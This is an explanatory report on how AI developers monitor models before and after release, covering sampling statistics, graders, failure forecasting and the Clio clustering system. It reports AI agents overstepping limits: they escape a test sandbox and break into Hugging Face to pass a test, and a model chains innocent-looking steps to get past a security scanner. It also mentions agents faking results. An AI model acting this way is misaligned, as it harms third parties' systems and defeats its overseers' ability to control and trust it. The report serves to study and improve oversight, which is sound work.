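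A developer can also learn a lot without releasing a model to the public. OpenAI let a limited number of its own staff use the long-running model, under monitoring, and saw faults that its tests had missed. Once, the model got past a security scanner through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. The company paused access, built new tests from these failures, added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. OpenAI says the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The experience is good evidence for starting small, but because the public wasn't involved, it only weakly supports public release.

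### Problems that begin before release

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has argued that public release is too late to start looking for danger. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* described three earlier risks. Thieves may steal a model, employees may misuse it, and during training or internal use an AI agent may pursue goals that nobody gave it. Researchers who study dangerous pathogens take strong security measures long before anyone uses their results, and METR wants the same from developers of powerful AI.

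METR also notes that these stages differ in how far a company can undo them. If the company withdraws a model from the public, outsiders can no longer misuse it through the company's service. If it stops using the model internally, it ends the risks of that use. But once the model has been trained, it can be stolen, even if the company does nothing more with it.

A July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, strongly supports this argument. OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security weaknesses when AI agents running on these models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for a way to pass the test. METR's investigation found that roughly 700 agents took part over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).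 OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that a research model the company had never meant to release was mainly responsible. Monitoring that began at release would therefore not have covered that model.

OpenAI hadn't applied all the safeguards of its public products to these tests. It later found that running the models with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions could reduce their tendency to compromise computer systems in the same kind of test more than 100-fold. A model can therefore be more dangerous during testing than when customers use it. This complicates the advice to test for longer before release, because tests of dangerous abilities often remove safeguards on purpose.

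Better monitoring might have limited the damage. OpenAI already had monitors that read its agents' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring of this sort of behaviour.

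People at OpenAI had also seen warning signs. In late May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. The company didn't stop the problem even though monitoring had shown part of it in time, so a monitoring plan has to name who can halt a system and on what evidence.

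The break-in confirms only one of METR's three risks, since nobody stole the model and no employee directed the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. We can't turn that count into a rate without knowing how many times the agents ran.

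By November 2026, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before it went to outsiders. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, wants regulation to cover risky uses out of public view as well. A monitoring team should therefore start keeping records when a model first gets tools, which may be months before launch.

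### What to settle before release

Three things determine whether a developer can afford to learn about a problem after release: whether it can reverse the problem, whether its records would show it, and how fast the harm would build up. A simple formula connects them:

harm before correction ≈ *r* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂)

Here *r* is the number of harmful cases a week, *t*₁ is the number of weeks until the developer notices, and *t*₂ is the number of weeks it then needs to correct the problem. A fault that affects one in a million weekly ChatGPT users causes about 1,200 cases a week. If the developer needs three weeks to notice the fault and one to correct it, about 4,800 cases will occur. Poor records make *t*₁ longer, and if the developer can't correct the problem at all, *t*₂ is infinite. The formula assumes a steady rate, so it underestimates the harm from an attack method that spreads. It also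 doesn't account for how serious each case is.

The table applies these considerations to three examples.

| | Excessive flattery by a hosted chatbot | Help with cyberattacks from a hosted model | Release of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer reverse it? | Mostly. It can bring back the earlier model, but can't undo decisions that users have already made | Partly. It can close an account, but can't undo a break-in | No. Other people keep their copies |
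| Would its records show it? | Yes, if someone examines the replies. Users' ratings may hide it | Sometimes. An attack can look like ordinary security work, or consist of steps that each look innocent | No, when people run the model on their own machines |
| How fast could harm build up? | Over days or weeks of conversation | Within hours or days | Copies can spread within days, and harm may follow at any time |
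| What to settle before release | Whether the new model flatters users more than the old one | The most it can do with good tools, and whether the safeguards hold | The most it can do after others have fine-tuned it and removed its safeguards |
| What can wait | How often it happens in real conversations, and to whom | Who attempts it, and which new tricks they use | Only lessons for the next model and warnings to other people |

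Flattery is the best candidate for a behavior that developers can leave to study after release, but they should still run a quick check for it first. Some of OpenAI's testers had sensed a problem with the flattering update, and acting on their doubts would have been far less disruptive than withdrawing a model that hundreds of millions of people were using.

Speed matters most with cyberattacks. In the July incident, the agents went from finding exposed passwords and keys to controlling large parts of Hugging Face's systems in about two days. A team that reviewed a sample of conversations once a week could have missed the whole episode. A developer that finds a strong cyberattack ability in a model can first release it to a small group of trusted users, which is one of the options OpenAI lists for models too risky to release widely.

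A developer that plans to publish a model's parameters can host the model first and learn from its use while the developer can still withdraw it. Anderljung and colleagues compare this delay to security researchers keeping a flaw secret until the affected company has had time to fix it. But waiting also delays uses that need an open model. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf said in ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* that the safety restrictions of closed models got in the way when the company tried to analyse the attack on its systems. It had to use an open model, which it could adapt and run on its own machines.

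## Choosing which records to examine and how many

A developer that leaves a question until after release needs the records to answer it. Conversations with the model are the obvious records to examine, but they leave out a lot, and developers have promised some customers not to read their conversations.

### What each source leaves out

| Source | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
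| Conversations | What people asked for and what the model replied | What people did with the reply, and abilities that nobody has tried |
| Agents' action logs | Which commands an agent ran, and which files and websites it opened | Why the user wanted this, and what the actions did to other people's systems |
| User ratings | Which replies people liked or disliked | The views of people who never rate replies, and harm from replies that people like |
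| Complaints | Problems that upset somebody enough to write in | Harm to people who don't know that a model was involved, or whose model it was |
| Public forums | New tricks, often with examples | How common a trick is, and discoveries that people keep to themselves |
| Reports by outside researchers | How a model fits into a larger operation, such as a fraud | How many similar operations nobody has investigated |

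*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), describes further gaps reported by people who do this work. Some employees ask a chatbot certain questions through a personal account, even though their employer provides an approved tool. The employer then has no record of the conversation, and the developer may not realise it was about work. One participant said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, so harm that isn't newsworthy may never enter the public lists.

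Sharing logs with outsiders would fill some of these gaps, but it can expose users even if the developer removes their names. A stranger may be able to work out whose agent it was from the times and details of its actions.

### A spam campaign that looked like marketing

SentinelLABS's *AkiraBot*, a report by the security firm SentinelOne's research team, shows how little a developer may learn from its own records. AkiraBot is a program that advertises a dubious service for raising a website's search ranking. It copies text from a small business's website and sends it to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with a message template. The model writes a sales message that mentions what the business does, and AkiraBot posts it through the site's contact form or chat window. AkiraBot gets past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep programs out, and hides its location by routing its traffic through other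 computers.

Each message was different, which probably helped the spam get past filters that look for repeated text. The bot's logs listed more than 420,000 targeted websites, and the logs from January 2025 recorded over 80,000 successes.

OpenAI's records of these requests would have shown a customer asking for short marketing messages, a common and legitimate use. The bot's instructions described the model as a helpful assistant that generates marketing messages. The evidence of spamming was elsewhere, in the code for defeating CAPTCHAs and the lists of websites. SentinelLABS had copies of the bot's files, which contained all of this and two OpenAI keys, the codes that identify a customer of the programming interface.

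Some victims complained on the review site Trustpilot rather than to OpenAI. SentinelLABS found one-star reviews there of the advertised service, some from people the service had spammed. A shop owner who receives an unwanted message cannot tell which company's model wrote it.

The oldest files date from September 2024. About seven months later, in April 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported that OpenAI had disabled the key in response to the findings. SentinelLABS doesn't mention whether OpenAI had already noticed the account.

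The campaign may also be older than its use of OpenAI's model, since SentinelLABS found a 2023 spam comment that resembles the bot's templates. The model probably only made an existing business's spam harder to filter.

OpenAI's own records contained one clue, a customer sending the same template for thousands of unrelated businesses. An honest marketing agency might do the same, so the pattern would have justified a closer look but not a ban.

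### Traffic that developers can't or don't read

How much a developer can search depends on its contracts. According to OpenAI's API documentation, the company keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law or a threat of harm requires it. These logs may include prompts, replies and the labels classifiers gave them. If this limit applied to AkiraBot's requests, OpenAI would have deleted most of their text before SentinelLABS published its report.

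Approved customers can have their content left out of the logs. Under one such arrangement, Zero Data Retention, OpenAI doesn't keep prompts or replies after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that staff can't review the content. Automated checks still run, but they judge each interaction separately, so they could miss a task that someone has split into innocent-looking steps, as the long-running agent did to get past OpenAI's security scanner.

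OpenAI's proposed remedy, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI was testing it with early customers in August, and the system would send the company only a narrowly defined safety signal. This could help OpenAI catch known kinds of misuse, but it seems much less useful for discovering new ones, because somebody has to decide in advance what the signal will report.

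In June 2026, Anthropic adopted the opposite policy for its most capable models, requiring at least 30 days' retention with no exemptions. Eligible customers could still use earlier models without retention. Anthropic has since softened this rule. It now offers some businesses a temporary no-retention option for internal applications, and in autumn 2026 it plans to start letting businesses keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

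A customer may also use a model through another company's cloud. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers certain models only to customers who agree to share data with the model's developer. In an example from its documentation, a customer can't use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 under the default setting.

Records from ordinary business accounts can be limited too. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* says that qualifying organisations can set how long the company keeps their data. Rao and colleagues write that a company's promises to business customers may also legally prevent it from sharing the data it does hold.

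Consumers can also make their conversations unavailable to investigators. If a chatbot offers temporary chats and deletes them after a few weeks, investigators who learn of a fault after that can't search those chats for it. And when people run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer receives none of their conversations.

If a use occurs only among customers whose conversations a monitoring team can't see, examining a larger sample of other customers' conversations won't reveal it. The team should therefore record which traffic it could search, and when.

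### How many conversations to examine

Suppose that a fault occurs in a proportion *p* of conversations, and that a team picks *n* of them at random. The chance that one conversation doesn't contain the fault is 1 − *p*. If the conversations are independent, the chance that none of them contains it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so

chance of seeing the fault at least once = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For a 95% chance, (1 − *p*)^*n* has to fall to 0.05. When *p* is small, the required *n* is about 3/*p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

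| Prevalence | Conversations needed for a 95% chance of seeing one case |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 in 100,000 (0.003%) | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

The rule also gives an upper limit on prevalence when a team finds no cases. If the team examined 100,000 conversations, it can be 95% confident that the prevalence is below about 0.003%. For a product with 100 million conversations a day, that limit still allows up to about 3,000 cases a day.

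*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) shows that such figures depend on what counts as a failure. It compares a strict definition, which counts only harmful replies, with broader ones that first add failures to refuse, then gibberish.

A team needs a much larger sample to measure how common a fault is than to see it once. The margin of error on a count is roughly twice its square root, so the team needs about 100 cases to estimate the prevalence to within 20% of its value. If the fault occurs in 0.003% of conversations, finding 100 cases means examining about 3.3 million conversations.

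These figures assume a random sample, which is an inefficient way to look for something rare. A team can instead concentrate on conversations where it expects problems, such as very long ones or those that led to complaints. But it can't then assume that problems are as common in all traffic as in its sample. It can correct for this by sampling each kind of conversation at a known rate. If the team examines one in ten long conversations and one in a thousand short ones, each problem it finds in a long conversation represents about 10 in the full traffic, and each one it finds in a short conversation represents about 1,000.

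### Many conversations from one account

The formula also assumes that each conversation is an independent chance to see the fault, which isn't true when the same people appear in the sample repeatedly. Suppose that 3 in every 100,000 accounts belong to spammers who use the model only for spam, and that every account has the same number of conversations. Spam then makes up 0.003% of both accounts and conversations.

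If the team takes one conversation from each of 100,000 accounts, it has a 95% chance of finding spam. If it takes ten from each of 10,000 accounts, the chance falls to 26%, even though the total number of conversations is the same. These figures assume that an account's conversations are either all spam or all legitimate, so reading more than one from the same account adds no information. Real users are less consistent, so the loss will usually be smaller.

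A team can keep a few very active accounts from dominating the sample by choosing accounts at random and taking one conversation from each. The result then describes accounts rather than conversations, and the two can differ greatly when activity is very uneven. It also helps to know who is behind each account, because one API key may serve an application with a million users, and one fraudster may have fifty accounts.

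AkiraBot shows the limits of random sampling. It had 420,000 targets over about seven months, or roughly 2,000 a day. If each target needed one request and OpenAI's interface handled a billion requests a day (a number chosen only for the example), one request in 500,000 would have come from the bot. A random sample would need 1.5 million requests for a 95% chance of including one of them. Even then, a reader would see a single harmless-looking sales message. Searching for accounts that send the same template thousands of times would have been more promising, although it would also have turned up legitimate businesses.

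### When most alarms are false

A person reading one conversation per minute would need about 1,700 hours to read 100,000 conversations. Developers therefore use graders, which are models or programs that label conversations automatically. But when the behavior they are looking for is rare, a grader's mistakes can easily outnumber the real cases it finds.

Take a fault that occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations, and a grader that catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. In a million conversations:

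- There are 10 real cases, of which the grader catches 9.
- There are 999,990 other conversations, of which it flags about 1,000.
- The team receives about 1,009 flags, and fewer than 1 in 100 is real.

Counting every flag as a real fault would put the prevalence at about 0.1%, a hundred times too high. The number of flags wouldn't reveal a trend either. If the fault became twice as common, that number would rise from about 1,009 to 1,018, but chance alone can easily move it by 30 or more.

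Lowering the false-alarm rate would help much more than catching more of the real cases. Reducing the rate from 0.1% to 0.001% would leave 19 flags, 9 of them real, which a person could check in an hour. A grader that caught every real case but kept the 0.1% false-alarm rate would produce 1,010 flags, 10 of them real.

A team can get close to this with a second check. Suppose another grader examines only the 1,009 flagged conversations, catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others. That would leave about 18 flags, about 8 of them real. This works only if the two graders make different mistakes. If both mistake crime fiction for a confession, the second will repeat many of the first one's errors.

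Missed cases are harder to deal with. In this example, the grader misses one case per million conversations, so the team will almost certainly not find one by reading a few thousand unflagged conversations. Instead, the team has to test the grader on known cases, perhaps from complaints or from testers who deliberately provoked the fault. Those cases may be more obvious than the ones the grader misses, in which case its true catch rate is below 90%.

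### Kinds of use nobody has seen yet

A grader has to know what it is looking for. To estimate how much of the traffic consists of uses that nobody has noticed, a team can use a method named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. The team first sorts a random sample of conversations into kinds of use, for instance by grouping similar ones, and counts the kinds that appear exactly once. Then

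share of traffic belonging to unseen kinds ≈ kinds seen once / conversations examined

Suppose a team examines 10,000 conversations and finds 300 kinds of use, 40 of which appear only once. The estimated share of all conversations that belong to kinds the team hasn't seen is 40/10,000, or 0.4%. If the product has 50 million conversations a day, that is about 200,000 a day.

Someone who had read all but one of the 10,000 conversations would find the last one to be of a new kind only if it was among the 40 that are the sole examples of their kind. If the last one were picked at random, that would happen 0.4% of the time. The next conversation should be of a new kind about as often, which is why this method works.

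The estimate measures the share of traffic that comes from unseen kinds of use, but not how many kinds there are or whether any of them is dangerous. The 0.4% could be thousands of rare uses or, though this is very unlikely, one popular use that the sample happened to miss.

The estimate also depends on how finely the team divides the uses. If "writing emails" is one kind, few kinds will appear only once, but if the team separates emails to landlords from emails to dentists, many will. The estimate is therefore most useful for comparing samples of the same size, sorted in the same way. If it rises from one month to the next, people may be finding new uses for the model.

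Repeated use by one account distorts this estimate too. If one user contributes six conversations about an unusual hobby, that hobby no longer counts as a kind of use seen only once, and the estimate comes out too low. Taking one conversation per account avoids this. Labelling errors can make the estimate too high, because a misunderstood conversation may look like a new kind of use.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

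Many tests can't use samples as large as those above, but a team may still be able to learn something about how likely a failure is before one occurs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how close a model came to failing on each prompt, then predicted failures in a much larger set from the prompts where it came closest.

A model's replies vary, so a prompt that fails to get dangerous instructions out of it may succeed once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues call this chance the prompt's *elicitation probability*. They can often calculate it from the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token, without waiting for the bad reply to appear. The forecast then takes four steps:

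1. Calculate the elicitation probability *p* of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which is higher for riskier prompts.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. These points often lie close to a straight line.
4. Extend the line to estimate the score that only one prompt in *n* would reach, where *n* is the number of prompts expected after release.

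If the line is straight, the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by the same factor every time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In this invented example, the factor is two-thirds:

| Number of prompts | Expected elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 |

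A test of 1,000 prompts would probably produce no failures, but its results suggest that someone sending 100,000 prompts would find one that causes a failure in about 1 of every 60 tries.

The forecast can also cover the combined risk from all the prompts. If their elicitation probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance of at least one bad reply is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…, which is the earlier detection formula with a different probability for each prompt. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a bad reply, the chance of at least one is 63%.

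To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. Using several of Anthropic's Claude models, they forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 from samples of 100 to 1,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The average error across all settings was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, so some of the misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

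Most of these tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence. A model can give the same information in many other words, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment. They sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. In this experiment, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time.

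All of this assumes that the test prompts resemble those that people will send later. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the two sets differ, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model. Their largest forecasts also covered far fewer prompts than a popular chatbot receives in a day.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a serious weakness in the method when they tried it on real prompts labeled toxic in a public collection of conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

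Their explanation is that a small test may lack the kind of prompt that causes the worst failures. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, but ten billion prompts after release will include about a hundred. If those prompts work differently from ordinary ones, results from ordinary prompts contain little information about them, and no method of extrapolating can fix that. Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model to make its failures easier to forecast. This reduced forecasting errors in their experiments, but they tried it only on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

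A low forecast is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, but a high one is a good reason to investigate before anything goes wrong. Jones and colleagues suggest recalculating the forecast on live traffic after release. A developer could then see the riskiest prompts getting closer to success, and the forecast would depend less on an outdated test set.

Another approach is to estimate the probability of a rare failure in stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does this for extremely long or repetitive replies. The program starts with random prompts. At each stage, it keeps the prompts with the worst results and generates similar ones that do at least as badly. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of three stages, the probability of passing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. The method needs only the model's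 replies, and as few as 200 of them. But the prompts are artificial strings of tokens, so the probabilities are useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often real users will see the failure.

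## Finding unknown kinds of use in conversation records

Before a team can estimate how much of its traffic belongs to kinds of use it hasn't seen, it has to sort conversations into kinds. The obvious method is to write a list of categories and have a model choose one for each conversation, as Chatterji and colleagues did with their 24 topics. This works for uses the developer already knows about, but it can hide a new use by splitting it across categories, much as those topics split up personal advice. If people started using a chatbot to rehearse arguments with their landlords, the model might count some of these conversations as role-play, some as legal advice and some as personal writing, and nobody would know why all three totals had risen slightly. If the list includes an "other" category that grows, the team learns that its list is out of date but not which categories to add.

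A team can instead group similar conversations first and name the groups afterwards. Anthropic built a system called Clio to do this with conversations from its chatbot, Claude. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, including its prompts, in enough detail that other researchers have built their own versions.

### One conversation, step by step

Take an invented user, Dan Price, who writes: "My landlord, Mrs Novak, won't fix the boiler at 14 Mill Lane. Pretend to be her so I can practise asking." Claude plays the landlord for ten messages. If this conversation is in the sample, Clio handles it as follows:

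1. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, answers questions about the conversation. Each answer is a *facet*. Asked what the user wants, the model might write that he wants "to practise asking a landlord for a repair". Anthropic's prompt limits the answer to two sentences and forbids names, places and other proper nouns, so Dan, Mrs Novak and Mill Lane should disappear here. Other facets include the language and a score from 1 to 5 for how concerning the conversation is.
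2. Another model turns the summary into a *vector*, a list of 768 numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, so Dan's lands near one about practising a request for a pay rise.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the vectors into *k* groups. It places *k* points among the vectors, assigns each vector to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its vectors, and repeats until little changes. Dan's summary joins others about rehearsing difficult conversations.
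4. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names and describes the group. It sees 50 random summaries from inside the group and the 50 nearest from outside, which helps it work out what sets the group apart. It might choose "Rehearse difficult conversations with landlords and employers".
5. The larger model also proposes broader groups and assigns the small ones to them. Dan's group might go under "Prepare for interviews and negotiations", and that one under "Give personal and career advice".
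6. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A model then scores each remaining description from 1 (it could identify a person) to 5 (it identifies nobody), and Clio removes those that score 1 or 2. A group called "Rehearse arguments with the landlord of 14 Mill Lane" should fail this check.

An analyst sees the names, descriptions and sizes of the groups, but not Dan's conversation. The analyst can discover rehearsing as a use this way even if nobody thought of it beforehand. The analyst can also colour a map of the groups by another facet, such as language, to see where Spanish is common.

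The number of groups shrinks by a constant factor at each level of the hierarchy. With 1,000 small groups, 10 broad ones and three levels, the factor is (10/1,000)^(1/2), or one tenth, so the middle level has about 100 groups. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, of which $45 pays for the first step. They keep the values of *k* secret because people running many accounts together could use them to work out how much they can do before their activity forms its own group.

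### How Anthropic checked the groups

The researchers read samples of Clio's output at each step and tested the whole system on model-generated conversations about known topics.

| What they checked | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 200 conversations, half of which safety tools had flagged | 96% accurate |
| Names of groups | 183 groups | 99% accurate for ordinary conversations, 96% for flagged ones |
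| Membership of groups | 5,904 assignments | About 3% didn't clearly belong |
| Sorting by topic | 19,476 invented conversations in 15 languages | 94% correct; guessing would get 5% |
| Sorting by harmful topic | 19,488 invented conversations | 84% correct |

In the test that produced the 94% figure, the researchers gave Clio the 20 correct broad topics and let it assign its small groups to them. The result shows that the small groups kept the information needed to recover a known topic, but not that Clio would have found a topic missing from the list.

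They also ran Clio without the topics, but judged those results by eye. Most of the groups were sensible. However, many conversations about geopolitics ended up under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues", where an analyst would be unlikely to look for them.

None of these tests measures how common a new use must be before Clio reveals it. A developer could find out by adding invented conversations about a made-up use to a real sample, first ten, then a hundred, then a thousand, and noting how many it takes before Clio puts them in their own group.

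### What Clio found

In a sample of one million conversations from October 2024, the largest broad category was web and mobile app development, at 10.4%, followed by content creation and communication, at 9.2%, according to the list Willison reproduced on his blog. The broad categories contained thousands of smaller groups. In some of these, people had Claude interpret their dreams, run tabletop role-playing games or model road traffic. Tamkin and colleagues call these groups interesting but don't report whether anyone at Anthropic had expected them.

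The safety cases are better evidence that grouping conversations helps find misuse. AkiraBot's spam looked like ordinary marketing when read one message at a time, and Clio can expose that sort of abuse because it compares conversations. It grouped a large set of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together, and removed them. Another group contained sexual role-play from many accounts using the same elaborate prompt structure. In a third case, staff used Clio's results to find accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Several of these operations varied their wording enough to evade a search for repeated text.

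Anthropic also used Clio to find mistakes in the classifiers that flag harmful conversations. The researchers had Claude score how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, then compared each group's average score with the share of its conversations the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect), and where they disagreed, one of them was probably wrong.

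The classifiers flagged requests for help with CVs, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details. They also flagged security-related programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. But they often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes.

This comparison assumes Claude's scores are correct. When people scored 200 of the conversations, their rankings agreed well with Claude's, but not perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.84). This check can't reveal mistakes that people and Claude both make.

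Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic ran Clio only on conversations that a model had judged to be about American politics. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic then removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibit. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't prove that a use is absent and isn't suited to finding a single case of extreme misuse.

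### Groups that mislead

Clustering tends to hide rare uses in larger groups. Suppose that in one conversation in 100,000, a user rehearses a talk with their landlord. A sample of a million contains about ten of these, and k-means may put them in a group of 1,000 conversations about job interviews. The model that names the group is given 50 random summaries from it, so there is a 60% chance that none of them describes a landlord rehearsal. Even if one does, Anthropic's prompt instructs the model to choose a name that fits most of the group. If the ten formed their own group, a minimum group size of 50 would remove it.

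A team would need to sample about five million conversations to get 50 like this. It could also filter the conversations first, as Anthropic did for the elections, but then it would need some idea of what to look for.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) adds two causes. The company sometimes merges groups that are too small to publish, so one published group may combine unrelated activities. Clio also assigns each conversation to only one group, although roughly 10% of conversations on Claude's website cover several topics.

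Clio can make conversations look less harmful or more harmful than they are. It would probably have put the romance scammers who used ChatGPT to translate messages between supervisors and workers in a group about workplace translation. But Anthropic's prompts encourage the model to describe harm plainly, and slightly favour group names that do so. Anthropic warns that, as a result, the model may label legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and correct answers given without hedging "overconfidence".

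The problem is worse if an analyst's question assumes that every conversation contains an answer. In a hypothetical example from Anthropic, an analyst asks Claude for each user's attitude to running, and Claude might describe someone who wanted book recommendations as disliking running and preferring to sit still. Similarly, if the analyst asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find a fault in every one. Anthropic therefore recommends allowing "nothing notable" as an answer, or first using a separate classifier to select problem conversations.

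A new group can appear even when people aren't doing anything new. Two runs of Clio on the same conversations give different groups, because the models' wording varies. Changing the summarising prompt can change the groups much more. Suppose the prompt is for a summary of what the user wants in April, but is changed in May to one of how the user feels. Dan's conversation may move from a group about housing to one about anxiety, and the anxiety group will look new.

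To rule this out, a team can process both months' conversations again with the same prompt and models, group them together, and check which month each group's conversations came from. If the landlord rehearsals are mostly from May, the traffic itself probably changed. To measure the increase, the team should then add the new use to a fixed list and count it with a classifier, as Anthropic also recommends. The fixed list keeps the counts comparable from month to month.

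### Anthropic's usage reports and outside studies

Anthropic has used Clio for public research as well as for its own monitoring. In 2025, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues applied it to more than four million conversations to study which economic tasks people do with Claude's help. Anthropic still chose the question for this study, which was what work people were doing rather than what they were asking for.

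Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups each wrote their own questions. By then the company had renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights". The researchers received grouped results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May 2026, but never saw the conversations themselves.

A Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people gave Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. These shares depend on Claude's judgement of which work is consequential and who is directing. The 2024 accuracy figures come from topic summaries, so they don't cover such judgements.

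Oxford researchers studied how people feel while using Claude. Anthropic removed one question from their results because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading categories. Anthropic's staff can revise a question over many weeks, but the outside research groups had to test theirs on WildChat, a public collection of conversations. People use chatbots more casually in WildChat than they use Claude, so some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories for Claude conversations. Such errors were "hard to catch" because no one could read the underlying conversations.

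METR studied Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by comparing Claude's guesses of how long tasks would have taken without AI to how long they took with different Claude models. Early results suggest that newer models save more time. This is useful evidence of how valuable agents are, but the study didn't look for unexpected uses.

To find uses that a user's request doesn't reveal, a team would also have to summarise what the agent did. An agent asked to "tidy up this folder" might rename some photos or delete a company's financial records. Clio can in principle summarise such actions, because an analyst can ask which programs the agent ran or which kinds of files it changed. Anthropic ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude operated a computer, soon after releasing that feature in October 2024. It used the results to improve its safety measures and act against some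 users' accounts, but Tamkin and colleagues don't describe the groups of conversations Clio found.

Outsiders also can't learn about every new trick from the published results. Anthropic shared most of the groups that described misuse, but withheld those that explained how users got around its safeguards. These and other redactions affected less than 5% of the groups in each study.

### The privacy objection

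Dan thought he was rehearsing a conversation in private. He may have agreed to terms that let the company analyse aggregated data, but that is different from knowing that a model will summarise his dispute for researchers. Mrs Novak agreed to nothing. Once a company has a tool for searching everyone's conversations, it may find other uses for it, and a government may demand the results. People who fear this may stop asking about an illness, a divorce or an employer's crimes. On this view, removing names doesn't answer the objection, because the harm begins when a company treats private conversations as material for study.

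Tamkin and colleagues reply that the public needs to know how people use AI, and that tests before release can't show this. Clio also spares staff from reading vast numbers of conversations. Anthropic promises on its help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* that employees get no access to raw conversations when it uses Clio to study broad patterns.

Clio's privacy protections for published results did well in Anthropic's first tests. About 10% of raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of summaries, and a check of the group descriptions found none. But the evidence that the checking model was accurate came mainly from examples with invented private details inserted, such as names and addresses, and a description can identify someone without containing either.

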